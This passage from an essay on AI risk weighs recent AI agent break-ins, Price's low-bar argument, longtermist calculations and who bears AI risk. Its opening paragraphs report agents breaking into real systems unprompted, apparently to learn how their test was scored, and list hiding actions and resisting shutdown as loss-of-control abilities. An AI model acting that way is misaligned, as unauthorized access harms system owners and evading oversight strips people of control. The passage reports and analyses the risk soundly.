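The break-ins show that agents can now break in without anyone telling them to, and that two of the leading companies failed to contain them. They also make a serious AI cyberattack more plausible, because the agents had the necessary skills and the companies' precautions were poor.

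The break-ins are much weaker evidence about extinction. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how their test was scored. They met none of Vermeer's four requirements. They did not aim at extinction, run any physical system that could cause it, recruit people to help, or show that they could survive without their operators. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists abilities that AI would have to improve greatly before a loss of control was possible, including long-term planning, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown. The break-ins are mostly evidence about another ability on that list, gaining access to real systems. Axios also cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which judged before the summer that current systems could not cause a loss of control.

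Ball and other sceptics blame people for the break-ins, and the Los Angeles Times reports that some seem to have happened because managers left agents unattended. Human carelessness can itself make a catastrophe more likely, so a forecast of what AI will do has to include it, just as a forecast of road deaths has to include drunk drivers. If people are to blame, the risk does look more tractable, because better supervision is easier to achieve than a new theory of machine minds.

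### How low the bar should be

The philosopher Huw Price had already criticised *Nature* for telling people to stop discussing an AI doomsday. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) develops that objection into a general rule, arguing that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that rubber seals in the boosters might fail in cold weather, and managers overruled them. NASA's managers aimed for a risk of one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the real risk at about one in 100. For a technology that might kill everyone, Price suggests a standard at least as strict as that of commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights.

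Price argues that the two sides therefore have different burdens of proof. A criminal court requires much more of the prosecution than of the defence, because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. Similarly, wrongly dismissing an extinction risk would be worse than wrongly worrying about one, so people who want to dismiss the risk need very strong evidence, and people who want others to take it seriously need much less. Price thinks *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to be as certain as their dismissal required.

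A common objection to this kind of reasoning is called Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises you an enormous reward tomorrow. However little you trust him, he can always name a reward so large that handing over the wallet looks like a good bet. If tiny probabilities of huge outcomes always counted, anyone could stop any technology by imagining a big enough disaster. Price accepts the worry as reasonable in general and says people have to rely on experts to separate real dangers from invented ones. But he thinks the objection does not apply to AI, because the probabilities that leading scientists give are "very far from tiny".

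Critics have several reasons to reject the burden he assigns. The first is that those probabilities come from the forecasters whom Vermeer calls prophets, so anyone who distrusts the forecasts will not accept them as the answer to Pascal's mugging. Price replies that decision-makers often have to work with imprecise estimates from experts, and that NASA had no large trials to rely on either. This is true, but the Challenger engineers knew how rubber behaved in the cold, and nobody has comparable data on superintelligence.

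Price also assumes that a false alarm would do little harm. Vermeer thinks people care a great deal about the benefits of AI, and he would not give up those benefits to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. El Louadi thinks that attention to extinction misdirects money, lets the largest companies present themselves as the only ones who can be trusted with AI, and leads people to accept present harms as the price of avoiding an apocalypse. He offers little evidence that these effects occur, but if they do, a false alarm harms the people whom AI is already hurting, and they would want the burden of proof divided more evenly.

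Even if Price is right to set a low bar for taking a risk seriously, a risk that meets it need not take priority. A one-in-10-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths. That is worth some researchers' time, but it might not outrank a fraud or a dangerous chatbot that is certain to harm thousands of people. Price doesn't claim that it would. He wants the same community to work on both kinds of risk, and calls the polarisation between the camps an unnecessary distraction. His argument is therefore a good reply to people who want the subject dropped, but much weaker support for the neglectedness argument.

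### Future people and people harmed now

Longtermists would reply that the figure of 800 deaths leaves out everyone who would never be born. David Thorstad, the philosopher who has accused politicians of hiding behind existential risk, challenges this reply in his 2023 paper *High Risk, Low Reward* while accepting that those people count.

Let each century of human life be worth v, and let the chance of extinction be r in every century, including this one. If humanity gets through this century, the expected value of this century and all the later ones together is v ÷ r. Now suppose that somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f. The chance of getting through the century rises by f × r, so the gain is:

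(f × r) × (v ÷ r) = f × v

The risk, r, cancels out, so removing all of this century's risk would be worth v, one century of human life, and cutting it by a tenth would be worth a tenth of a century. That is an enormous benefit, but far smaller than the trillions of lives in the longtermist calculation. If the danger returns every century, surviving this one mostly means facing it again in the next. Believing that the risk is very high every century therefore doesn't show that reducing it now is astronomically valuable.

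Longtermists such as Toby Ord answer that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period, and that if it survives, better institutions and technology could keep it safe for a very long time. Suppose the risk is 17% this century and 0.01% in every later one. If humanity survived this century, it could then expect about 10,000 more, so cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 15.3%, would add about 170 centuries on average. If the risk stayed at 17% in every century, the same cut would add only a tenth of a century. The longtermist case therefore requires pessimism about this century and great optimism about later ones. Both forecasts could be right, but the second is even harder to test than the first.

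Thorstad's argument does not affect Shulman and Thornley's case, which counts only people alive today.

The philosopher Alice Crary objects to the calculation itself. In *The Toxic Ideology of Longtermism* (2023), which builds on her earlier criticism of effective altruism, she argues that longtermists look at suffering from an abstract standpoint that hides the social arrangements producing it. Someone who only counts wrongly flagged defendants, for example, may find too few to matter much and never ask why courts trusted the software, why its errors fell on black defendants and who made money from it. Crary thinks that movements against racism and economic exploitation ask such questions, and that a method built on adding up benefits tends to undervalue those movements.

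Longtermists have some good replies. A person who suffers in 2126 suffers as much as one who suffers today, and ignoring people because they live later looks like the kind of exclusion Crary opposes. Greaves and MacAskill also argue that their conclusion doesn't depend on always maximising the good. They say that even people who reject maximising should choose something close to the best option when the stakes are very high and the action breaks no promise and violates nobody's rights. Longtermists can also ask who profits from building superintelligence, although Crary complains that their method seldom leads them to do so.

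The argument from high stakes is convincing for a donor with spare money but not for a company that has wronged somebody. Derek Mobley claims that Workday's software screened him out of jobs because of his age. If a court agrees, Workday will owe him a remedy, and it could not fund research on loss of control instead, even if that research would save more lives. His claim is a matter of justice and does not depend on how many other people the money could help. A defender of the neglectedness argument can therefore accept that compensating victims comes first, and apply the argument only to resources that nobody is already owed.

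Some people would go further and give priority to identifiable victims even when no one owes them anything. If 330 million Americans each ran a 0.01% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe, a man certain to spend five years in prison because of a faulty program would have a stronger complaint than any one of them, but their risks would add up to 33,000 expected deaths. Philosophers disagree about when such small risks should be added up, though governments do it whenever they require seat belts or pay for vaccines, and it would be strange to make an exception only for AI. Adding up is less persuasive here, however, because the probability of an AI catastrophe is disputed, while the prisoner's five years are certain.

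### Who carries the risk and who decides

In the Delphi study, the specialists also rated how vulnerable each group was to each risk and how responsible it was for dealing with it. They rated users and the wider public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk, but as only minimally to moderately responsible. They rated the developers of general-purpose models and the authorities that regulate them as most responsible, and companies that supply computing power as barely vulnerable. One specialist gave the example of a biased lending program, where the bank takes some risk but the person who doesn't get the loan is much worse off.

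MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* compares this with aviation, where passengers are exposed to the risk and engineers and regulators are responsible for managing it. Binding standards, inspections and lawsuits make airlines careful, but according to the paper, comparable rules for AI hardly exist yet. The gap matters to both camps, because product harms and catastrophes can both fall on people other than those who cause them.

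Current AI harms and a future catastrophe would fall on different people. Wrongful arrests and refused loans fall mostly on those who already have the least power, which is why critics describe them as injustices. Extinction would kill everybody, but the risk of it could still be unfair. AI executives expect to get rich if things go well, while a farmer in Malawi takes on the risk with almost no share of the profit. A catastrophe short of extinction would be even less equal. In a long blackout, the first to die would include patients on home ventilators and people too poor to leave.

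People who agreed on the probability of a catastrophe would still disagree about who should decide whether to accept the risk. The Los Angeles Times, citing Reuters and the Financial Times, reported that a leaked draft of Anthropic's share prospectus warned that the company's work could pose "existential risks to humanity". Investors who read that warning can choose not to buy shares. The farmer has no such choice, and neither does a defendant when a court scores him with software he has never heard of. Legislators could give the defendant a say fairly easily, for example by letting him see and contest his score. The farmer is harder to help, because he cannot vote in the countries where companies build the most powerful models.
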